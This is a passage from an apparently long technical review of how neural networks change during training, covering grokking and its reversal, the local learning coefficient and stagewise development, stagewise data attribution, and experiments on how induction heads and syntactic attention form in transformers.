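It is unclear how general this growth is. The long experiment included only three networks, and Nanda and colleagues trained theirs for 40,000 epochs with weight decay and still found only five key frequencies. The results possibly differ because Schiffman also used dropout, which randomly sets internal values to zero during training and may encourage spare copies. Dropout stayed on both when weight decay continued and when it stopped, so it does not cause the growth alone, but the growth may depend on it.

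Some internal measures keep changing after grokking. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of directions it uses to a significant extent. In MLPs that learned modular arithmetic, the rank at grokking was three to five times its final value. In one case, it fell from about 48 to about 12. In transformers, it was only 1.3 to 1.5 times the final value. When Truong added layer normalisation (a rescaling step) to a transformer and changed nothing else, the share of the fall in rank completed by grokking dropped from 87% to 25%.

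Truong and Schiffman measured different quantities in different networks, so their results do not conflict. Truong also cites Sivasankar's measure of how well a network's Fourier circuits are synchronised, which on average reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. One measure can therefore settle well before the behaviour changes and another long afterwards, so there is no particular reason to expect the checkpoint where accuracy jumps to show the finished mechanism.

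### Reversals and the cause of the delay

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a network replaces a memorised solution that already gets every training question right because a generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large logits with smaller parameters. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn, but weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. In their simulation, generalisation was not delayed if both circuits were learned equally fast, and did not happen if the generalising circuit was less efficient.

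A network needs larger parameters to memorise more examples, but a general rule covers new examples without any increase. Memorising should therefore be more efficient only below a critical training set size. Varma and colleagues supported this by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks that relied almost entirely on the general rule. Only the memorising networks needed larger parameters for larger training sets.

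If this is right, grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned addition modulo 113 perfectly and continued to train them on a small subset of the same pairs. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The strength of weight decay did not affect this threshold. Ungrokking is good evidence for their account because the general rule still gave the correct answer for every pair in the subset. If training had reached the rule by moving randomly among solutions, there would be no obvious reason for the network to return to memorising.

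Restricted loss would show the general mechanism forming in such a network, but the finished network memorises, as after transient in-context learning.

Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with partial test accuracy, which was 83% in one example. They call this semi-grokking. It is weaker evidence for their theory than ungrokking, because the theory allows it but does not require it. Other networks spent millions of epochs at partial accuracy, or passed through several plateaus, before they generalised fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that with each rise in accuracy, a more efficient generalising circuit replaces an earlier one, but they did not examine the circuits to check.

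The largest gap in their account, as they acknowledge, is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may itself have a similar bias. Later experiments confirm that weight decay can help but is not essential. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), very small networks learning addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% with a setting of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes many failures without weight decay to rounding errors in the step that converts logits into probabilities. With more precise arithmetic or a more stable version of this step, networks grokked without weight decay.

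In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks on only 20% of the pairs, too few for them to generalise on their own. The networks did generalise when also trained to match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. This worked without weight decay, even though the overall size of the parameters kept increasing. The result is clear evidence that networks can generalise without their parameters shrinking, but it does not establish that the critical size is wrong, because the other network supplied information that the training pairs lacked.

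*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) explains the delay without two circuits. In a linear network, some combinations of parameters have no effect on the training answers but cause errors on new inputs. Only weight decay shrinks these combinations, so when it is weak, the delay should be inversely proportional to its strength. Kim reports that delays in modular addition follow this pattern, and Schiffman found nearly the same relationship. But circuit efficiency also predicts longer delays with weaker weight decay, so the timing does little to distinguish the two explanations. The rise in excluded loss is more useful because it shows that the part of the network producing the training answers changed in the network Nanda and colleagues studied, whereas in Kim's linear case that part stays the same while the other combinations shrink.

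Generalisation can also disappear without any change to the training set. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay grokked and then, after extremely long training, lost their ability to generalise. The circuit efficiency theory does not predict this, because it assumes weight decay and explains ungrokking as an effect of shrinking the training set.

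## Detecting internal change without a hypothesis about the rule

Nanda and colleagues could use restricted loss to track the Clock mechanism through training only because they had already worked it out. For most abilities of a language model, nobody has a candidate mechanism to track. Some researchers therefore look for stages in how a network's parameters or internal states change, without first guessing what the network is learning.

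One such method comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed largely by Sumio Watanabe. It deals with models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions.

### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how many ways the parameters can vary near a solution without raising the loss. Take a single parameter w whose best value is 0, and ask how wide a range of values keeps the loss within a small amount ε of its minimum:

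| Extra loss when w moves away from 0 | Width of the range at ε = 0.01 | Width at ε = 0.000001 | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.2 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.063 | 1/4 |
| none | unlimited | unlimited | 0 |

Each parameter's contribution to λ is the power of ε at which its range shrinks. The contributions of independent parameters add up, so λ resembles a count of the parameters that matter, with each adding at most 1/2. A lower λ means a simpler solution. λ differs from curvature. A loss of 100w² allows a range only a tenth as wide as w² does, but both ranges shrink at the same rate, so λ is 1/2 in both cases.

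Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer. To estimate it, a researcher starts from a checkpoint and takes many small, noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

λ ≈ c × (average loss during these steps − loss at the checkpoint)

where c is a constant that the researcher sets. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the wandering does little harm and the estimate is low. Strictly, the theory defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, got stable estimates throughout training anyway, but they regard the reason as an open problem.

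### A trade-off between loss and complexity

The theory links λ to stages through Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't have a single set of parameters. It spreads probability over all possible settings and shifts this probability towards those that fit the data. The share that a region of settings receives depends on its free energy, F, and a lower F means a larger share. For a region around a good solution, Watanabe's formula is approximately

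F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the solution and log is the natural logarithm. Free energy is the total loss on the data plus a complexity penalty that grows much more slowly than n.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A's but a λ 10 higher. B's lower loss gives it an advantage of 0.01n, and its higher λ adds a penalty of 10 log n. At 1,000 examples, the advantage is 10 and the penalty is 69, so the learner favors A. Both reach 91 at about n = 9,100, and beyond that the learner favors B.

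The preference changes quickly because probability depends exponentially on F. If we ignore the smaller terms the formula leaves out, the odds are about 19,000 to 1 in favour of A at 8,000 examples and about 2,700 to 1 in favour of B at 10,000. A Bayesian learner can therefore go through stages, moving abruptly from a simple solution to a more complex and accurate one.

This theorem is about Bayesian learning. It does not apply to gradient descent, because gradient descent moves one set of parameters along a path and never compares whole regions. Researchers are still testing the hypothesis that λ also governs the stages of ordinary training. Earlier experiments by Chen and others on small autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, provide some support. In these experiments, both Bayesian learning and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data,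 and the estimated λ changed suddenly at the switches.

### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ at many checkpoints of two transformers and placed a boundary between stages wherever the λ curve briefly levelled off. The first transformer was a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They then looked for changes in its behaviour and structure during each stage.

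| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predicts from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | uses position; predicts common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
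| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | nothing significant |

A separate measurement supports each match. For the first stage, the researchers counted how often each token follows any given token in the training data and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions. The two were closest at about step 900. For the second stage, they set the vectors that encode position to zero, which had almost no effect on the model's performance before step 900 but harmed it increasingly afterwards. They identified the heads by testing where each one attended in random sequences, and measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th token and the 50th.

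The boundaries are not obvious in the loss curve, so λ added information. They also recurred with other seeds. All five runs had the first four stages, and in three of them the last stage split further.

However, a boundary does not show when a mechanism begins to form. The heads that later made up the induction circuit began reading from and writing to shared directions in the residual stream near the start of the second stage, long before the induction heads showed their typical attention pattern. A boundary's position also depends on how often researchers save checkpoints, how much they smooth the curve, and how flat the curve must be to count as level.

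### Stages that the loss curve hides

The second network, with about 50,000 parameters, learned linear regression in context. Its input was a list of pairs (x, y), in which each y was a weighted sum of the entries of x plus noise. These weights changed from one list to the next, so the network had to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in λ | What the researchers found |
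|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | predicts about 0 for every x |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | learns from the pairs in the input |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | gets worse on unusually large x; many weights shrink to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the same changes continue and spread to earlier layers |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | nothing significant |

A network that ignores the earlier pairs does best by guessing zero, because the weights average zero across lists. The first two boundaries are clear in the loss. In the 280,000 steps after step 40,000, λ fell by more than 50 and the network became less reliable on inputs of a kind that was rare in training, while the loss hardly moved. This is the study's best example of an important change that is visible in λ but not in the loss. All five seeds gave the same five stages. Standard measures of curvature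 detected only one of the four boundaries.

The falls in λ also create a difficulty for the theory. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, both the loss and λ decreased, so on these estimates the later solution has a lower free energy for every n. If the terms left out of the formula are small, the theory gives no reason for a Bayesian learner to settle on the earlier solution first. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that no current theory fully explains these stages. They think part of the fall in λ comes from the weights that shrank to zero, because these weights multiply internal values and, once they are zero, many parameters in the next step of the computation no longer affect the output.

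### Which examples matter at each stage

A rise or fall in λ does not identify what the network learned. Lee, Smith and colleagues use the same theory to get closer to an answer in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025). Data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a network. Standard methods give each example one score for the whole of training, but Lee and colleagues measure influence separately at each checkpoint.

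They estimate it by sampling parameters near the checkpoint, as in the estimate of λ, and recording the loss on every example. If the losses on examples i and j tend to rise and fall together, giving more weight to i would also lower the loss on j, but if one tends to rise when the other falls, it would raise the loss on j.

During a transition, a Bayesian learner divides its probability between an old solution and a new one, as at n = 9,100 above. If the new solution has a share p, the transition adds

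p(1 − p) × (fall in loss on i) × (fall in loss on j)

to the covariance between the two losses, where each fall is the old solution's average loss minus the new one's. With falls of 1 and 2, the extra term is 0.5 when the two solutions have equal shares and only about 0.02 when one of them has 99%. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and most strongly for the examples on which the solutions differ most. If the new solution is worse on j, the extra term is negative, which can turn a helpful example into a harmful one.

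Lee and colleagues first checked this on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of various animals and plants. Such a network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first, training on a dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example hurt its learning about sparrows. Influence peaked at the points where the network's internal states for the two groups separated. Removing an example for only a short period of training had the largest effect when that period fell at the peak.

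They then applied the method to Pythia language models and grouped tokens by their role in the text. Tokens that continue a pattern from earlier in the input began to change in their influence on one another at about step 128. This influence grew until about step 30,000 and then fell. Tigges and others had found a similar rise and decline in the induction circuits of these models. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became harmful as the models learned to tell them apart.

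This is more informative than λ alone, because a peak comes with a list of examples. In the linear network, the list is almost an explanation. In the language models, Lee and colleagues chose the groups of tokens in advance, so the method still relied on hypotheses there. A list can also fit several rules, as with the sums that require a carry.

### Hidden states of a training run

An earlier approach uses simple statistics of the network instead of the shape of the loss. In the 2023 paper *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu and colleagues trained networks repeatedly with different seeds and recorded measures such as the size, mean and variance of the weights at each checkpoint. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these records. This model assumes that the measurements come from a process that moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical values. Fitting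 it gives estimates of those values and of the probability of each move between states.

The result shows the possible sequences of states that runs can pass through during training. For example, most runs might go from state 1 to state 2 to state 4, while a few go through state 3 instead of state 2. Hu and colleagues applied the method to grokking tasks, image classification and language modelling. They found "detour" states that only some runs entered and that slowed training.

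The method compares many runs at once, so it is well suited to studying how seeds change the course of training. Its states are harder to interpret than a change in influence. A state in which the weights are large and shrinking might correspond to the cleanup phase of grokking, but weight decay can shrink a network's weights whatever rule the network uses. Two runs can also pass through the same states and finish with different mechanisms if the recorded statistics do not distinguish them.

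### Representations that collapse and recover

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for warning signs in the internal states themselves. The main measure, RankMe, roughly counts the directions that a set of internal states uses. It is 2 if the states vary equally in two directions, and about 1.4 if one direction accounts for 90% of the total strength and the other for 10%.

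Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty. A network counted as having acquired a task when its accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. In every network, RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps or so and then recovered. The networks acquired easy tasks during or soon after this fall, but usually needed thousands more steps to acquire addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication.

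Billa reports that for these hard tasks, representations collapsed before the network learned the task at every network size, though a table in the appendix gives 89% for two of the sizes. But this order is almost guaranteed if representations collapse near the start for every task and hard tasks take much longer to learn. To be a useful warning sign, the collapse would also have to be absent when the network never learns the task.

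One of Billa's own results counts against the paper's claim that RankMe can indicate whether an ability is coming. In Pythia-2.8B, RankMe collapsed at step 32. Accuracy on a logical deduction task was zero until step 10,000 and reached 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. The smaller Pythia-410M had almost the same collapse at the same step, but its accuracy never rose above 28% and later fell to 4%.

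Probes gave somewhat better evidence of hidden progress. Just before the smallest network learned two-digit addition, a probe could read 75% of the answer tokens from its internal states, while the network got 43% of the answers right. Most of this gap could arise because the probe was scored on single tokens and the network on whole answers. A three-digit answer with 75% accuracy per digit would be right about 42% of the time if the mistakes were independent. For copying five digits, the probe read 81% of the tokens, which would give about 35% of the answers under the same assumption, but the network got none right. The difference in scoring does not explain that result. The internal states contained the information, though the probe may have done some of the computation needed to extract it.

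For modular arithmetic, RankMe fell to about 2 in networks of every size. Billa suggests that this reflects the two dimensions of a circle. Even if it does, a value of 2 would not distinguish Clock from Pizza, because both use circles. RankMe also reached its low point thousands of steps before most networks could do the harder versions of the task, so the low point may have little to do with the finished mechanism.

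Billa also estimated λ in the smallest network. The estimate peaked at around step 400 and then declined, with no separate event before the network learned each task. This is a limited test of the method Hoogland and colleagues used, because a single λ covered eight tasks that the network learned at different times.

### From a detected change to a rule

The case for these methods is that a network with thousands of checkpoints has far too many places to search for circuits, and a boundary in λ narrows the choice. *Stagewise development in neural networks*, a post that accompanied the study by Hoogland and colleagues, presents stage detection as independent of the particular model and data. Hoogland and colleagues accept that researchers still have to interpret a change after detecting it.

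Researchers can also make the measurements more specific. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated λ for individual attention heads instead of the whole network and used it to follow how the heads came to differ. They can also estimate λ on one kind of data at a time. A change confined to two heads and to repeated text would suggest a much shorter list of possible rules than a change in the whole network. Barez and colleagues count this programme, developmental interpretability, among six main orientations in the field.

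A sceptic can reply that these studies relied on other work to identify what had changed. Hoogland and colleagues recognised the induction circuit because Olsson and colleagues had already described it, along with tests for finding it. Where no such description was available, they learned much less from detecting a change. They could not explain why λ fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and they found no significant change to match the last stage of either network. The size of a change also helps little, since λ rose by similar amounts in the language model's first two stages, although the network learned different things in each.

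λ can even change when the rule does not. If a weight shrinks to zero and the parameters that depended on it stop mattering, λ falls, but the network may compute the same function by much the same steps. Hoogland and colleagues also caution that their experiments do not establish that changes in λ cause changes in structure or behaviour.

The sceptical answer seems right about identification, but detection is still useful. In the permutation task, a researcher could not tell from the learning curve whether a network still relied on parity or had learned it first and later discarded it. If discarding parity changed λ after accuracy had levelled off, the researcher would have a reason to probe the later checkpoints again. They would then need the probe and a patching experiment to determine whether the network had stopped using parity or had only lost some parameters it no longer needed.

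## Testing a mechanism by changing training

In an ordinary training run, a researcher can see that a structure and an ability appeared together, but not that one produced the other. Most measures of a network change during training, so many will rise together. Two sharp jumps at the same step are better evidence, but both may depend on a third change. For example, later layers may begin to use the outputs of earlier layers. An induction circuit needs this, and many other circuits may too, so they could all start to work in the same short period. A researcher who knew only about induction heads might credit them with the whole improvement.

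Ablating the heads in the finished network tests whether the network uses them now. It doesn't test whether the network needed them in order to learn. For that, a researcher has to change training itself, for instance by preventing a structure from forming, and compare the result with a normal run. Together, the two experiments have four possible outcomes:

| Remove the structure from a normal finished network | Prevent the structure throughout training | Simplest explanation |
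|---|---|---|
| ability disappears | ability never appears | the network uses the structure and finds no substitute |
| ability disappears | ability appears anyway | the network uses the structure but can learn another way |
| ability remains | ability never appears | the network needed the structure to learn, but no longer needs it |
| ability remains | ability appears anyway | the structure is not necessary for either |

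Only the third outcome distinguishes learning an ability from using it. In the first, the altered network lacks the structure during both training and the final test, so either absence could explain its failure. Even the third outcome requires a check for spare copies of the structure.

### Moving the jump in in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters, each trained once. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, then stayed nearly constant. A difference of 0.4 means the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer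 models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues recognised that a common cause, such as learning to combine layers, could explain the coincidence. They also had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, which makes a coincidence less surprising. They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. The researchers mixed each key with the one before it:

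new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the key at C now contains information about the preceding B, so an induction head needs only one layer. If induction heads produce the jump, it should now appear in one-layer models and happen earlier in two-layer models. Both predictions were correct.

This is good evidence that the jump does not require combining attention layers, because the altered one-layer model has only one. It is weaker evidence that induction heads alone are responsible, because the change lets every head use pairs of neighbouring tokens, which may also help with other things. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the jump. They left open whether large models also use other mechanisms or switch to different ones later in training.

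Their strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the jump to the end of training. In small models with MLPs, the effect was harder to interpret because removing a head also disrupts any MLP that uses its output. The researchers had no ablations for their full-scale models, although their boldest hypothesis was that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models.

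For those models they relied partly on examples. Some heads that copied random sequences also did more abstract tasks, such as attending to the matching word in a translation. Another task used lines like "June grape: 1", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. On such tasks, one head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them. In a survey four years later, Barez and colleagues still describe the ablation evidence as causal for the attention-only model.

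### Supplying parts of the circuit

The fact that the two jumps happen at the same time also doesn't explain why induction heads form suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied this by clamping, which means setting chosen activations to specified values throughout training while the rest of the network learns.

They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a version of the handwritten-character task from their later study of competing strategies. In this version, the labels changed at random between sequences, so memorizing them was useless. The network first plateaued at 50% accuracy, where it divided its probability between the two labels in the input instead of among all five. Then the loss dropped suddenly, induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

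All eight heads in the second layer came to behave somewhat like induction heads. Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. But with Head 3 as the only head left in that layer, accuracy was still about 98%. Removing heads only one at a time would therefore have made the most useful head look almost irrelevant.

The researchers then trained the network from scratch with only one working head in the second layer, and repeated this for each of the eight heads. Every version learned the task, though later than the full network, so no particular head was necessary for learning, but having several made it faster.

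To explain the sudden drop, Singh and colleagues used a simple model in which success depends on the product of several quantities. Take three numbers a, b and c that must have a product of 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent gives

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

and similar equations for b and c. If all three start at 0.1, growth is slow at first, as with the two weights in the linear network, and the product reaches one half only at about t = 9.1. If someone sets c to 1 from the start, this takes about 2.3, still with a slow beginning. If b and c are both 1, the equation becomes da/dt = 1 − a, and the product reaches one half at about 0.6 with no plateau.

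Clamping also gives different information from a progress measure. With b and c clamped, a is already above 0.99 at t = 5. In the normal run, a has reached only about 0.2 by then, because b and c are holding it back. A researcher who tracked a through the normal run's checkpoints would see a plateau and then a jump, and might mistakenly think a is hard to learn.

Singh and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the real network, restricted to one second-layer head. They divided the circuit into three steps: recording the previous token in the first layer, matching the current character with those records, and copying the label found there to the output.

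| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| attention to the previous token | the rest of recording; matching; copying | similar |
| recording | matching and copying | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| copying | recording and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
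| recording and copying | matching | nearly smooth |
| recording and matching | copying | smooth, with no plateau |

The loss fell more or less smoothly when the network had to learn only one of the three parts, but it plateaued and then dropped suddenly when the network had to learn two or three together. This is strong evidence that the interaction between the parts makes the change sudden. The results also showed that copying affects the timing, although most earlier research had treated copying as easy and concentrated on matching.

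Adding more characters and adding more labels both delayed the drop in the ordinary loss curve, so a researcher could not tell from the curves alone which part of the circuit was responsible. Clamping separated the two causes: with the other parts supplied, more characters slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

Singh and colleagues fixed activations rather than weights because the result of fixing weights depended on the random seeds. In that simpler experiment, which gave a network the trained first-layer weights of another network, the second layer learned much faster when both networks had started from the same random values. Different networks store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, and a second layer has to learn which directions to read.

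### Other heads in the finished models

These experiments explain how induction heads form in small networks, but a large language model may later depend on something else. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

A function vector is an internal vector that represents the task a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite in "hot: cold, tall: short, early:". Adding it to a model's internal states can make the model perform the task without any examples. To find the attention heads that carry such vectors, Yin and Steinhardt took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and scored the head by how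 much this shifted the model towards the right answer.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are correlated, and in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads. Ablating induction heads can therefore also remove heads that contribute to function vectors.

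When the researchers removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they removed random heads. When they repeated the ablation but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell no more than it did with random removal. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

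The researchers spared heads with both properties when testing either kind of head, and only the function-vector heads remained important. This weakens the objection that sparing such heads biases the comparison because they are still induction heads. The result is strong evidence about these tasks, at least in the larger models, but in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

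The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Using earlier text to predict the next word and learning a task from a few examples are both called in-context learning, but they depend on the two kinds of head to different degrees.

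The original claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Induction heads account for most of the measured in-context learning in small attention-only models, and they contribute to later-token predictions in larger ones. They also matter for repeated patterns in some larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* showed this with ablations on artificial sequences. But the claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models is false if "in-context learning" means learning tasks from examples.

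The training record helps explain how the earlier evidence could mislead. Induction heads appeared well before function-vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw many induction heads become function-vector heads but never the reverse. A researcher who identified the mechanism at the jump and assumed it stayed the same would have missed this change. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their argument was stronger for the time of the jump than for the end of training.

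Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn, and that this mechanism then replaces induction because it works better. Biderman and colleagues interpret the finding as models relying less on induction heads once they have memorised tasks in their weights. Both explanations fit the order of events. That order also does not show that the early stage was necessary, since a head's starting weights may suit both jobs.

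### Suppressing and promoting syntax

Researchers can test whether an ability depends on a structure that forms earlier in training by preventing that structure from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a masked language model. During training, 15% of the tokens in a text are hidden, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides.

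In the phrase "builds ugly nests", the words "builds" and "ugly" help predict "nests" because both have a direct grammatical relation to it. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in such relations. One may attend from nouns to their adjectives, and another from objects to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and measured it by how often the best head for each relation pointed to the right word. They tested grammar separately, using pairs of similar sentences in which only one was acceptable, and counted how often the model scored the acceptable one higher.

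In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attention structure rose abruptly at the start of this fall and then levelled off. Grammar scores began rising rapidly soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling. The changes were still sudden when the researchers used continuous measures, so the scoring method did not cause the suddenness.

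This order suggests that the structure led to the ability, but there was also a reason for doubt. Across different seeds, models with more of the structure were not consistently more capable. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum, over grammatically linked words, of the strongest attention weight between them)

A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. If a passage has 20 linked pairs whose strongest weights average 0.6, the penalty at λ = 0.001 is 0.012. The model can reduce it to 0.002 by lowering the average to 0.1.

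When the researchers suppressed the structure throughout training, neither the structure nor the grammatical ability had a clear onset, and the model's predictions were worse in the long run. The structure was therefore necessary for good grammar under these conditions. When they promoted it throughout training, the loss improved early but ended up higher than in normal training.

Permanent suppression alone can't show that the structure was needed for learning rather than for use, because the model also lacked it when tested. Earlier research had found that pruning specialised heads of this kind does more damage than pruning others, which suggests that finished models use them. The result belongs in the first row of the table above.

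The model whose syntactic structure was temporarily suppressed had its own early drop in loss at about step 6,000, and it briefly did better than both the normal model and the one with the structure promoted. Chen and colleagues concluded that it had learned an alternative strategy that normally competes with the syntactic one. If so, suppressing the syntactic structure for a while might let a model benefit from both strategies.

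They tested this by removing the penalty at different points. A model trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps later did better than the normal model. This advantage lasted well after both had acquired the structure and the grammatical ability, but it was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty continued past the onset of the alternative strategy, the model performed worse and the structure stayed suppressed long after the penalty was removed. Models did worst when the penalty was removed during that onset.

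Ablating a finished model could not have shown that the same temporary change helps at one time and does lasting harm at another. The lasting block is good evidence that what a model learns early can affect which structures it forms later. It is less clear that competition between two strategies causes the block. The early drop in loss shows that the suppressed model had learned something useful, but it does not identify a strategy. Switching off a penalty in the middle of a rapid change may also disrupt training for other reasons.

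### Choosing the mechanism through the data

Researchers can also steer a network by changing its training data, which leaves every part of it free to learn. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) does this with a task that has two solutions. Each sequence contains a trigger token twice, and the network has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is the same as the token after the first. In each training sequence, ℓ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another ℓ come between the token after it and the second trigger.

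With ℓ = 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. A network can get every training sequence right with either an induction head or a positional shortcut that connects position 9 directly with position 5. If the test has one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five before the second, the second trigger is still at position 9 but the answer is at position 3. The induction head still finds the answer, while the shortcut picks the irrelevant token at position 5.

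Kawata and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer after a single large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. Its attention contained both the positional and the induction solution, and their relative strength depended on how varied the training lengths were. A sequence with ℓ = 3 strengthens the connection from position 9 to position 5, while one with ℓ = 4 strengthens the connection from 11 to 6. But all sequences with the same trigger strengthen the same induction rule. More varied lengths therefore divide the positional signal among more connections without weakening the induction signal.

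If q(ℓ) is the proportion of training sequences with length ℓ, the researchers' measure of diversity is

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths)

A lower R means more diversity. If every sequence has ℓ = 3, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, R is about 0.27, and for lengths from 10 to 15 it is about 0.20. Longer sequences help because the shortest lengths produce the strongest positional signals.

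Kawata and colleagues prove that the network generalises to unequal gaps when R is below a certain threshold, and fails on some of them when R is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of possible trigger tokens, up to constant factors, because the network has to learn the induction rule separately for each trigger. If processing a sequence of length ℓ takes ℓ² units of compute, using lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 in proportions of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% brings R down to 1/4 with the least compute.

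In experiments, more varied lengths improved accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced the errors that the shortcut predicts. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but with a more gradual transition. This is strong evidence that the training data can determine which mechanism the network learns in this task. The proof covers only part of how an induction circuit forms, because the one-layer network received the previous token's identity as part of its input and did not have to learn to record it.

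The diversity of a network's training data is evidence about which rule it uses. A network trained on only one length is more likely to use the shortcut, even if its training accuracy matches that of a network with an induction head. Testing both networks on unequal gaps would still be a more direct way to identify their rules.

### What an intervention can disturb

A change to training may create a mechanism that the normal run would not have used. Olsson and colleagues modified one-layer models so that they could form induction heads, which ordinary one-layer models cannot do. In the permutation experiments, pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism, but training them on parity first made them learn the parity-associative one. Both experiments show what a network can learn under the new conditions. To connect the results with normal training, a researcher also has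 to look inside normally trained networks.

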